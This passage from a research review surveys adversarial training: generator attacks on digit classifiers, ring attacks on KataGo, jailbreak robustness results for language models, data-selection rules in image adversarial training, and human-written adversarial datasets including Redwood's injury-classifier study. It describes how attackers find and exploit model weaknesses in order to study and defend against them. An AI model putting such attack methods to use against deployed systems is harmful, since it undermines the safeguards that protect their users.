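If each round of training removes some weaknesses, enough rounds might leave an attacker with none to find. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on handwritten digits in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*. Their attacker was a generator, a network that produces new images, trained to make digits that look real but fool the classifier. The generator didn't start from existing images, so no limit on pixel changes applied.

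In each round, they reset the generator to its original state, trained it for 5,000 steps against the current classifier, and added 80,000 of its images to a pool, never removing any. They then trained the classifier on the pool until it was almost 100% accurate. In the first few rounds, more than 80% of newly generated images fooled the classifier, and the generator could still achieve this after 30 rounds, with about 2.4 million images in the pool. An older attack whose generator didn't adapt to the classifier soon stopped working.

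Some of these successes may be labelling errors. In a separate experiment by Dunn and colleagues, people agreed with the intended digit for only 80% of the generator's images, so the classifier's different answer was sometimes correct. But the classifier had learned the earlier images almost perfectly, so labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain why each new set fooled it.

Go has no such labelling problem, because the rules decide who won. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attack on KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The attacker lets KataGo surround a group of stones with a ring, then captures the ring, a threat that amateurs notice easily. KataGo's developers then started a small fraction of its practice games from such positions, and it learned to beat the original attacker. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games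 against the defended program.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and also ran nine rounds of adversarial training of their own. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Its training data still included games from every earlier round. In the table, visits measure how much the program searches before each move, and even 512 visits are enough for superhuman play. The last column compares the computation used to train each side.

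| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, relative to KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Attack that exploits a "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Another ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
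| After nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |

The developers had added positions from both December attacks to the May 2024 version's training, but it still lost most games to a slightly different ring. The version with nine rounds of training lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers from earlier rounds, but new attackers beat it with variations that people find no harder to handle. That version was also weaker at ordinary Go than before, and lost 66% of its games to the undefended 2022 version.

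The training did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research group FAR.AI, reports that more search also helped the December 2023 version, cutting its attacker's win rate from 65% to 27% at 65,536 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still protect KataGo fully. Finding attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much compute as training the defence. A selection rule can only choose among attacks that the search has found, so if they are all variations on one ring, no choice among them will prepare the program for the gift attack.

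Later results from language models are slightly more hopeful. *CHASE* reports that the average StrongREJECT score on five attacks held out of training fell from 0.272 after one round to 0.162 after two and 0.115 after three. The shrinking gains could mean that weaknesses are running out, or that the attacker has stopped finding new ones. Howe and colleagues compared compute on both sides and found that when the defender doubled its training compute, an attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than twice as much compute. But larger models take more compute to attack, and if that trend continues, defence could eventually need less compute than attack.

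### A checklist for a claimed gain

1. Is there a random set of the same size, drawn from the same pool?
2. Did every arm get the same number of updates, and does the paper report the queries and computation spent on finding and scoring attacks?
3. How many times did the researchers repeat the training, and is the gain large compared with the spread between runs?
4. Did they make new attacks against each finished model, with the same number of attempts for each arm? Attacks made for another model can be very weak. Only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen in Bayoumi and colleagues' study worked when replayed once on Llama with the same defence.
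5. Do the tests include a type of attack that influenced neither the training nor the selection rule?
6. How often does each model refuse harmless requests, and are its other answers useful?
7. Are the test requests really harmful? Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. On a test like this, a model can improve its score by refusing harmless requests.
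8. Is the judge equally reliable for every arm? If attacks truly succeed half the time on two models, a judge that is 80% accurate on both can still report 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.
9. Did the researchers choose the checkpoint and the rule's settings before running the final test? If they tried twenty versions and reported the best, some of the gain is probably luck, and they need a new set of attacks to measure the rest.

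## Evidence from image classifiers

Image classifiers allow the cleanest tests of selection because researchers can check an attack's success against the correct label, and a full training run can take less than an hour. In most of these studies, researchers choose which images in a batch to attack, or how much weight to give each one, and discard the attacks after a single update. Few keep a lasting store of attacks, as Wang and colleagues did with their rehearsal buffer, so the results provide much more evidence about selection than about storage.

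### Attacking part of each batch

Ye and colleagues attacked a quarter of each batch, choosing the images by margin or by gradient alignment. They trained a four-layer network on MNIST and a standard image network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. They used 10 PGD steps in training and 40 in testing. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Images attacked | MNIST, clean | MNIST, under attack | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under attack |
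|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.98 | 0.00 | 89.27 | 11.55 |
| All | 97.78 | 91.14 | 78.73 | 38.02 |
| Random quarter | 97.37 | 88.98 | 71.28 | 30.23 |
| Quarter chosen by margin | 98.11 | 91.25 | 79.32 | 40.25 |
| Quarter chosen by gradient alignment | 98.26 | 90.77 | 73.48 | 32.19 |

Gradient alignment was only two points better than random choice on CIFAR-10. The paper reports no repeat runs, so the margin rule's 2.2-point lead over full training could be due to chance, though the rule's ten-point lead over random choice is less likely to be.

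Two of the control results are odd. PGD normally brings an ordinary CIFAR-10 network down to about 0%, so a remaining accuracy of 11.55% suggests that the test attack was rather weak. Attacking a random quarter of the images also gave lower clean accuracy than attacking all of them, although the model saw far more unaltered images. Kurakin and colleagues found the opposite trend on ImageNet, so the random-quarter run may have differed in something besides which images were attacked. The paper also announces a test with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that often finds failures PGD misses, but reports no results.

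Attacking only a quarter of the images saved less training time than expected. With ten PGD steps, it should reduce the average number of gradient computations per image from about 11 to about four, but training time on CIFAR-10 fell only 22%, from 256 minutes to 199. The paper describes this as nearly a twofold reduction.

Asante and colleagues argue that a margin can mislead because it describes the model at a single point. An image can have a large margin and still lie next to a region where the model's output changes steeply. Their proof constructs a classifier whose margin is $A$ at one image and shrinks by $n$ for every unit of movement in one direction, where $A$ and $n$ can be arbitrarily large. The label flips at a distance of $A/n$, so neither the margin nor the steepness alone determines how vulnerable the image is.

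Their score measures only steepness, which is the change in the model's output divided by the change in the image. They attacked the 20% or 30% of images with the highest scores, and compared this with choosing images at random, by the margin rule, or by an older rule based on loss. The tests used 50 PGD steps, and each figure is an average of three runs. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

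| Images attacked | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.7 / 93.9 | 73.9 / 36.1 | 43.5 / 14.2 | 37.2 / 8.8 |
| Random 20% | 97.3 / 91.8 | 71.4 / 32.0 | 42.3 / 10.2 | 29.0 / 8.8 |
| 20% by loss | 97.9 / 89.2 | 44.7 / 29.5 | 39.4 / 13.2 | 26.3 / 7.7 |
| 20% by margin | 98.8 / 91.6 | 73.6 / 31.9 | 42.0 / 12.8 | 31.2 / 5.9 |
| 20% by instability | 98.8 / 93.5 | 74.4 / 38.5 | 47.6 / 18.3 | 38.7 / 12.9 |
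| 30% by instability | 98.9 / 93.7 | 76.8 / 37.9 | 49.2 / 18.7 | 40.7 / 13.7 |

CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. The instability rule beat random choice on all four datasets and full training on three of them. The margin rule did much worse than in the paper that introduced it. It matched random choice on CIFAR-10 and was clearly worse than random choice on Tiny-ImageNet.

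The full-training baseline was weak, though. It reached only 36% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, while other researchers get about 52% from a network of similar size with the same limit on pixel changes. Even the network trained without attacks had just 83% clean accuracy. The runs were evidently short, since a full one took 19 minutes. A rule that speeds up early learning could look better in a short run without producing a better final model. On Tiny-ImageNet, matching full training under attack was easy, since a random fifth already did so.

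The timings also need careful interpretation. On CIFAR-10, training took 3.3 minutes without attacks and 18.7 with all of them. Attacking a fifth of the images should therefore take a little over 6 minutes, but training with the instability rule took 16, presumably because of the altered copies and the scoring. On CIFAR-100, the paper reports a time saving of 56%. The instability rule also took about 16 minutes there, but full training took 37, even though the dataset is the same size as CIFAR-10, so the two methods were probably run under different settings. Compared with the 18.7 minutes for full training on CIFAR-10, the saving would be about 15%.

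### Selecting after the attack

The older loss-based rule comes from Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training with informed data selection*. They attacked every image in a batch, pooled the attacked and unaltered versions, and updated the model only on the half with the highest loss. Compared with training on the whole pool, accuracy under a PGD attack was close and clean accuracy was slightly higher. Selecting by loss also gave better accuracy than selecting half the pool at random, mainly on clean images. Keeping less than half brought no further gain.

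This method still generates all the attacks, so it cut the time for 200 epochs by only 2%, from 20,200 seconds to 19,771. The rule selected mostly attacked images at first, but shifted towards unaltered ones after a few epochs. A fixed stored share keeps the same balance throughout training.

In *Batch-in-Batch*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) selected attacks more like a repository does. They made several copies of each image, started the attack on each copy from a different point, and trained only on the attacks that fooled the current model, so an image could contribute several attacks or none. Their tests used 50 PGD steps, three seeds and pixel changes of up to 8 levels.

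With a wide network trained on ten-step PGD attacks, this filter raised accuracy under attack from 46.3% to 49.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.6% to 59.4% on SVHN. Clean accuracy fell by just over one percentage point on both. On CIFAR-100, however, accuracy under attack fell from 25.2% to 23.4%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the filter discarded useful examples because CIFAR-100 has fewer images per class. A gentler rule, which always kept one attack per image, avoided that loss but brought little gain elsewhere.

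The experiment can't separate the effect of selection from that of the extra attacks, because no arm generated just as many attacks and kept a random subset. Wu and colleagues did test the spread-out starting points separately, and these added less than one point. They also reported each model at the checkpoint where it did best on the test set, which inflates the results for every arm. With four copies per image, a version using one-step attacks took about twice as long as ordinary one-step training, so this form of selection adds computation.

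### Removing images altogether

Another way to save time is to drop images from the training set. In *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) removed images once, at the third epoch, either at random or by loss. Their main loss-based rule removed equal numbers of the lowest-loss and highest-loss images, on the theory that low-loss images are redundant and high-loss ones are often mislabelled. They trained on one-step attacks, tested with AutoAttack, and averaged 30 runs for each condition.

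| Images removed | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under attack | CIFAR-10, minutes | MNIST, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 44.6 | 30.2 | 70.1 |
| Random 20% | 73.3 | 39.6 | 25.6 | 60.8 |
| 20% by loss | 70.7 | 37.8 | 26.4 | 67.4 |
| Random 60% | 64.0 | 33.5 | 16.0 | 65.5 |
| 60% by loss | 50.6 | 25.3 | 16.6 | 70.1 |

On CIFAR-10, random removal beat the loss-based rule by eight points when only 40% of the images remained, and both were far behind training on all the images. On MNIST, the loss-based rule beat random removal and matched training on the full data. The MNIST results had a standard deviation of 7 points or more in most conditions, so a single run could have produced almost any ranking.

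Much of the damage came from removing low-loss images, which had looked redundant. Removing only these images from CIFAR-10 severely reduced accuracy, both clean and under attack. Removing only high-loss images gave about the same accuracy under attack as removing images at random, but lower clean accuracy.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, used more elaborate rules to choose a new subset of images every 20 epochs. One rule selected images whose combined gradient resembled that of the full dataset. The other selected images that would most improve the model on attacked validation images. Training on 30% of CIFAR-10 was 3 to 3.5 times as fast, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 49.1% to about 42%. Clean accuracy fell from 82.7% to 75.7% with the first rule and 77.6% with the second. On CIFAR-100, training on half of the data was nearly twice as fast and lowered accuracy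 under AutoAttack by about three points.

The savings are real, but robustness falls short of the "similar or superior" level claimed in the abstract. Doubling the training to 200 epochs recovered less than 1.5 points. Li and colleagues knew that random removal had beaten Kaufmann and colleagues' loss-based rule, but they didn't include random removal as a comparison, so we can't tell what their own rules contributed.

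One of their baselines, an earlier method called Bullet-Train, offered a better trade-off between speed and robustness. It keeps every image but varies the amount of computation used on each. On CIFAR-10, it more than halved the time per epoch and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only 1.1 points, while clean accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.6%. With a different training loss, it saved less time and accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about three points. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) runs a simple attack on every image to find the most vulnerable ones, then attacks only those during training and uses the rest unaltered. It reports comparable robustness and training that is 2 to 3.5 times as fast.

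Keeping an image without attacking it seems much safer than deleting it. The model still learns what the image shows, and the developer avoids most of the attack computation.

### The dispute over hard examples

Several of these rules assume that hard examples are the most valuable. Researchers have disagreed about this for years and have published methods that take opposite approaches.

Friendly Adversarial Training, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses milder attacks. It stops PGD once the model gets the image wrong, or a few steps later, instead of running it for a fixed number of steps. It aims for the attack with the lowest loss among those that fool the model by a given margin. The idea is that an extreme attack can damage what the model has learned about ordinary images.

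A year later, at the ICLR conference, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), presented a method that puts more weight on vulnerable images. They argue that even large networks can't fit every attacked image, so the model should concentrate on those near the boundary between classes. They estimate an image's distance from the boundary by $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps it withstands out of a maximum of $K$, and give it the weight

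$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ shifts the whole curve. With $\lambda = 0$ and ten steps, an image that withstands three steps gets a weight of 0.98, one that withstands five gets 0.5, and one that withstands seven gets 0.02. The trainer then rescales the weights within each batch. In practice this comes close to selection, because the model almost ignores the images that are hardest to attack. All images count equally for the first part of training, when $\kappa$ means little.

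The gain looked large on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 53.8% at the end of training, compared with 46.7% for plain adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) then trained such a model and changed one detail of the attack, multiplying the model's raw class scores by 10 during the search for a perturbation. This leaves the predicted class the same but changes the gradient that PGD follows. The table shows accuracy under a stronger PGD attack, with 40 steps from each of five starting points.

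| Training method | Clean | Standard attack | Scores multiplied by 10 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.6 | 46.1 | 50.0 | 46.1 |
| Friendly Adversarial Training | 88.2 | 45.8 | 69.3 | 45.8 |
| Geometry-aware reweighting | 85.5 | 50.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

The ranking reversed. Multiplying the scores weakened the attack on the other two models but strengthened it on the reweighted one, because training had made that model's gradients too weak for PGD to follow. Running the ordinary attack for 200 small steps had barely reduced the reweighted model's accuracy, so a longer test would not have exposed the problem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had acknowledged that the method did not defend equally well against all attacks.

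This matters for the margin and instability rules, which also concentrate training on part of the data and were tested only against standard PGD. They may not have the same flaw, but those tests couldn't have detected it.

At the last checkpoints, friendly training has slightly higher clean accuracy than plain adversarial training and is nearly as robust. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also compared the methods at their best checkpoints, where friendly training's accuracy under the stronger attack was 46.1%, against 51.3% for plain adversarial training.

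#### Hard examples and overfitting

Adversarially trained networks are particularly prone to overfitting. Late in training, their accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while their accuracy on attacked test images falls. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, link this to hard examples, which they define as the images a model gets wrong most often during training. In their CIFAR-10 run, test accuracy under attack began to drop just as the model started to fit the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 training images, long after it had fitted the easiest ones.

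Removing those 10,000 images late in training raised accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% under a strong automated attack, but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered accuracy under attack to 49.7%. The benefit peaked with around 20% of the data removed and declined beyond that.

Further tests suggest that the model memorises hard images without learning much that applies to other images. Its accuracy under attack on the hardest 5,000 images reached up to 100% when they were in the training set and was about 0% when they were not. Part of that gap comes from how the images were chosen, since hard images are the ones models tend to get wrong. A network trained adversarially on only the hardest 10,000 images reached 8.7% accuracy on attacked test images, which is worse than random guessing among ten classes. Training on the same number of easy images gave 39.6%.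 In ordinary training, the two sets were almost equally useful.

Lee and colleagues also give a proof that adding hard examples always lowers robustness. The proof assumes that these images have no features that survive an attack, only fragile features and features the model can memorise. This assumption largely guarantees the conclusion. They accept that real images don't fit these categories so clearly, and that the best number of hard examples to remove depends on the dataset and the size of the attack.

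Their preferred remedy keeps every image but softens the labels. The model normally learns to give the correct class a probability of 100%. Softening lowers that target, and they lower it most for the hardest images, which reduces the pressure to memorise them. The table gives accuracy under the strong automated attack.

| Treatment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 27.4 | 35.2 | 33.1 |
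| Remove the hardest 10% | 52.6 | 28.1 | 40.9 | 33.2 |
| Soften all labels equally | 52.0 | 27.7 | 38.4 | 32.1 |
| Soften in proportion to difficulty | 54.0 | 29.3 | 42.0 | 34.8 |

Equal softening used the same total amount of softening, so the extra gain comes from matching the amount to each image's difficulty. Clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the untreated model's. The advantage also held against smaller attacks, whereas removing hard images slightly hurt performance when the attack could change each pixel by at most 2 levels.

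These results seem to conflict with those of Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that dropping high-loss images from CIFAR-10 did not improve accuracy under attack. Timing may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues waited about 90 to 100 epochs, while Kaufmann and colleagues dropped images at the third epoch, before the model had learned from them and when a high loss was a poor predictor of which images would stay difficult.

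#### Treating easy and hard images differently

In a 2023 paper, *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, Ge, Li and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by examining what each kind of image contributes. For each training image, they tracked the average probability that the model gave the correct class on attacked versions. Their training loss has one term for clean accuracy and another for keeping predictions stable under attack, which let them vary how strongly they trained on the 30% of images with the lowest averages and the 30% with the highest.

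Reducing the stability term on hard images raised clean accuracy with little loss of robustness, and increasing it on easy images raised robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. Applying either change to the other group gave a worse tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Ge and colleagues therefore recommend training for accuracy on hard images and for robustness on easy ones, which is nearly the reverse of geometry-aware reweighting. They note that the hard images are often difficult even for people to recognise, while the easy ones in a class look much alike.

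Researchers combined a stored, selected set of attacks with two methods that train on one-step attacks, and tested the results with AutoAttack over three runs. With the first method, robustness on CIFAR-10 rose from 38.4% to 40.6% and clean accuracy from 76.0% to 76.5%. With the second, clean accuracy rose from 76.1% to 89.2%, but robustness fell from 38.9% to 37.3%. The change also prevented a sudden drop to 0% in the second method's robustness partway through training.

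Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "hard". A hard image may be a borderline one that the model could learn to classify reliably, or one that it will never get right except by memorising it. Geometry-aware reweighting gives both kinds a high weight, because an image that the model misclassifies before any attack has $\kappa = 0$. The margin rule mostly skips confident mistakes, whereas choosing by loss favours them. That preference may be why clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 44.7% when Asante and colleagues selected only 20% of examples by loss.

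### Saving, matching and exceeding

Selection reduced measured training time by between 2% and about 70%. The large reductions come from methods that train on far fewer images or use much less computation to attack many of them. A random subset saves just as much time and needs no scores, so the savings alone don't justify a selection rule.

The evidence that a selected subset can match full training is mixed. Under standard PGD, the margin and instability rules matched only weak full-training baselines, and the margin rule's result did not hold in its one independent test. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, removing 60–70% of the images lowered accuracy by 7 to 19 points. Bullet-Train, which removed no images, came closest to full training while meaningfully reducing computation.

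The best evidence that a method can outperform full training comes from Lee and colleagues, whose softened labels helped on four datasets under a strong attack. But their method trains on every image and needs about 90 epochs to measure difficulty, so it improves robustness but not speed. No study here shows a small selected subset beating a well-trained full baseline under a strong and varied set of attacks.

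These experiments are also small. The largest dataset has 100,000 small images, and the networks are tiny compared with current language models. Kaufmann and colleagues' results changed direction between MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Wu and colleagues' filter helped on CIFAR-10 but hurt on CIFAR-100, so even switching between small datasets can change whether a rule helps.

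## Evidence from attacks written by people

A small pixel change leaves a photograph's label the same, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers who collect human-written attacks therefore have some people write inputs until the current model gets one wrong, and others check that the model, not the writer, made the mistake. The researchers use a simple selection rule, keeping the examples that fooled the model. They add these to the training data, train a new model and start another round.

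The main studies date from 2019 to 2023. Most of their models have a few hundred million parameters and pick a label or an answer instead of writing a reply, so the accuracy figures are outdated, but the comparisons between kinds of training data are still informative.

### Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) gave this loop its standard form. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely true, definitely false or neither. A worker received a passage and one of these three labels, and wrote statements to fit the label until the model misclassified one or the worker ran out of tries. Two other people checked each misclassified statement, and a third settled disagreements.

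| Round | Model under attack | Confirmed failures, share of all statements | Average tries per passage | Median time per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 125 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa, trained on round 1 | 8.1% | 6.4 | 189 seconds |
| 3 | RoBERTa, trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 8.6% | 6.4 | 157 seconds |

Failures became rarer after round 1, but training on attacks was not the only reason. The later rounds also replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger language model, and raised the limit on tries from five to ten. Round 3 added passages from news, fiction and other sources. The failure rate in round 3 was 6.9% on Wikipedia passages alone.

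The label check removed about half of the apparent successes. Over the three rounds, the model's label differed from the writer's on 18.5% of statements, but the checkers confirmed that the model was wrong on only 9.5% of all statements.

The test sets of Adversarial NLI contain only statements confirmed to have fooled the model, but its training set also includes failed attempts. Workers wrote about 169,000 statements, of which roughly 16,100 were confirmed to have fooled the model. Of these, 6,400 went into the development and test sets. The remaining 9,700 or so make up only 6% of the 162,865 training examples, so a model trained on the dataset learns mostly from unsuccessful attacks.

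These examples still helped. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with an equal number of them, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on round 1, from 26.1% to 42.9% on round 2, and from 27.1% to 42.0% on round 3. Guessing would give 33%. Accuracy on an ordinary test set hardly changed, going from 92.5% to 92.3%.

Nie and colleagues also found that confirmed failures were much more useful than the same number of unchecked examples. But the confirmed failures had more reliable labels, and the test questions had passed the same filter, so the advantage may not have come from fooling the model.

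Each new model trained on the data from all earlier rounds, with little sign of forgetting. BERT's accuracy on round 1 was 57.3% after training on two rounds of data and 57.2% after training on three.

### A randomised test of the selection rule

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) came closest to a controlled test in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages in one of three ways: to fool BERT, to fool another model, ELECTRA, or with no model involved. All three groups saw the same passages, wrote five questions on each and received the same base pay. Workers attacking a model also earned a bonus for every question it got wrong. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

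If two of the five questions written to fool BERT on a passage succeeded, one training set received those two, a second received two drawn at random from the same five, and a third received two ordinary questions on the same passage. Comparing the first two sets shows the effect of selecting only questions that fooled the model, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of writing questions to fool a model.

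The table shows results for RoBERTa after training on 11,300 questions of each kind from the BERT experiment. None of the workers had attacked RoBERTa. Each figure is the percentage of answers that were exactly right, averaged over ten runs. The last two rows are averages over several test sets.

| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random attempts | Trained on ordinary questions |
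|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| Random attempts to fool BERT | 64.9 | 70.3 | 67.0 |
| Ordinary questions | 67.9 | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| Three adversarial sets from another study | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| Twelve other outside sets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Training on only the successful attacks raised scores by 1.2 points on test questions that had passed the same filter. It lowered scores by an average of 4.6 points on the twelve outside sets, and random attempts did better on all twelve. Ordinary questions gave the best result on nine of them. The clearest exception was DROP, whose questions were also written against a model. Random attempts gave 38.1% there, and ordinary questions gave 24.4%.

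The selected set lowered RoBERTa's score even when it was mixed with other data. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the outside sets after training on 23,100 existing questions. Adding the questions that fooled BERT lowered the average to 42.2%, while adding random attempts raised it to 47.0% and adding ordinary questions raised it to 47.7%.

One likely reason is that a model trained on the questions that fooled BERT got little practice at common questions, such as those about dates. Among the 1,130 validation questions in each set, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 103 of the random attempts and only 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers wrote fewer questions about them and the filter removed many of those they did write.

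Workers' mistakes in marking the correct answers may also have contributed. If a worker marks the wrong answer to a question, a model that answers correctly appears to have failed. Keeping only the questions that the model appears to fail concentrates these errors, just as it concentrates an automated judge's mistakes. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about a fifth of the questions and discarded all the work of careless writers, but many individual errors could have remained.

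### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected their attacks in a single round. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* and reached a more favourable result. They returned to natural language inference but used only ten passages, so that 550 new statements per round could noticeably improve the model. One group of workers wrote without a model, another wrote against a model that never changed, and a third wrote against one that the researchers retrained after every round. The test consisted of 979 statements that researchers had written about the same ten passages without a model.

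Training on ordinary statements gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but the gains soon levelled off, while attacks on the updated model continued to help. After twenty rounds, the model trained on those attacks had 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, whose accuracy was therefore about 79%. Training on attacks on the unchanging model gave a result between the two, and all the differences were statistically significant. People scored 93.2%. However, each kind of data came from one group of 104 to 121 workers, so some of the gap between models could reflect who was in each group.

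The attacks also helped a different model, ALBERT. It reached 83.1% with ordinary statements, 84.6% with attacks on the unchanging model and 85.8% with attacks on the updated one.

The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest, because both found ordinary data better after a single round. Attacks eventually gave better results in the study by Wallace and colleagues, but the amount of data can't explain this. Wallace and colleagues had only about 7,000 checked statements of each kind, fewer than the 11,300 questions in Kaushik and colleagues' sets. They collected about 700 statements per passage, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' questions were spread over some 3,400 passages, about three per passage.

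Someone writing the 600th statement about a passage is likely to repeat an old idea, but has a reason to try something else if the model has already learned the old ideas. The measurements of variety fit this explanation. In samples of equal size, attacks on the updated model contained 10% more distinct word pairs than ordinary statements and were less similar to one another. Attacks on the unchanging model were slightly more similar to one another than ordinary statements were.

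The test sets differed too. Wallace and colleagues measured their gain on new statements about the training passages. On two outside test sets, models trained on each of the three kinds of data were about as accurate as the starting model. Twenty rounds of attacks therefore made the model better on the ten training passages, but not noticeably better at the task in general. That might satisfy a developer with a narrow product, but a general chatbot isn't limited to a fixed list of passages.

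Wallace and colleagues also trained on every statement that passed the label check, whether or not it had fooled the model. Their result supports asking people to write against an up-to-date model, but it doesn't support discarding the attempts that fail.

### Attacks on a weaker model

Human attacks are expensive, so discarding them with every new model would be wasteful. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) tested whether the attacks stay useful when the model changes. Workers wrote questions against three increasingly strong models: BiDAF (an older design), BERT and RoBERTa. Each model's training set held 10,000 questions, all of which had fooled that model.

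The table shows RoBERTa's scores after training on each set, averaged over ten runs. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Training questions | Tested on ordinary questions | Tested on questions that fooled BiDAF | Tested on questions that fooled BERT | Tested on questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
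| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training RoBERTa on attacks against the weakest model helped it almost as much with its own failures as training it on attacks against RoBERTa did, and helped more with everything else. Human-written attacks evidently stay useful longer than GCG suffixes, which can stop working after a small model update. This is probably because people exploit general difficulties, such as paraphrase or combining several facts, rather than the exact parameters of one model.

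The poorer results from attacks on stronger models may partly reflect worse labels. Three other people tried to answer each validation and test question. For 12% of the questions that fooled BiDAF and 17% of those that fooled RoBERTa, none of the three gave the recorded answer. The researchers removed these questions but did not check the training questions one by one.

When Bartolo and colleagues added the attacks to about 88,000 ordinary questions, the attacks no longer hurt RoBERTa's performance on ordinary questions. It scored between 86.5 and 86.7, compared with 86.3 when trained without attacks. On the hardest test, RoBERTa scored 45.9 when trained with attacks that had fooled it and 42.4 when trained with attacks that had fooled BiDAF, a gap of 3.5 points, up from 1.1.

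BERT retrained on the same data with a new random seed correctly answered 19% of the test questions that had fooled the original model. Those failures were specific to one training run, so the questions were poor candidates for a lasting repository. Nie and colleagues reduced this problem in rounds 2 and 3 by training several models and picking one at random for each attempt.

BiDAF did worse when trained on questions that had fooled it than when trained on ordinary questions. It scored 11.6 instead of 15.7 on such adversarial questions, and 20.9 instead of 54.3 on ordinary ones. The attacks were apparently too hard for it to learn from, like the impossible levels in reinforcement learning.

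### Redwood's search for rare failures

The studies so far measure average accuracy. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, was interested in systems where a single failure could be catastrophic. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a harmless stand-in for such a system. A language model had to add one sentence to a story without injuring any character, and a classifier rejected sentences that described an injury. The attackers tried to get descriptions of injuries past the classifier.

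The team collected attacks in three ways, retraining along the way:

- Contractors wrote them by hand, which gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the handwritten ones, which gave 12,514.
- Contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements, which gave 4,904.

Human labellers found an injury in only 46%, 21% and 62% of these examples respectively. The team also trained on the rest, labelled as harmless, so the training data included many safe sentences that resembled attacks. Each time the team added attacks, it removed the same number of ordinary examples, so every classifier trained on 166,210 examples.

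| Average time to find a failure | Before training on attacks | After training on all three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Finding a failure took about twice as long after adversarial training. The estimate without the tool is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes for the final classifier. For the main comparison with the tool, the team randomly assigned contractors a classifier each day without telling them which one it was.

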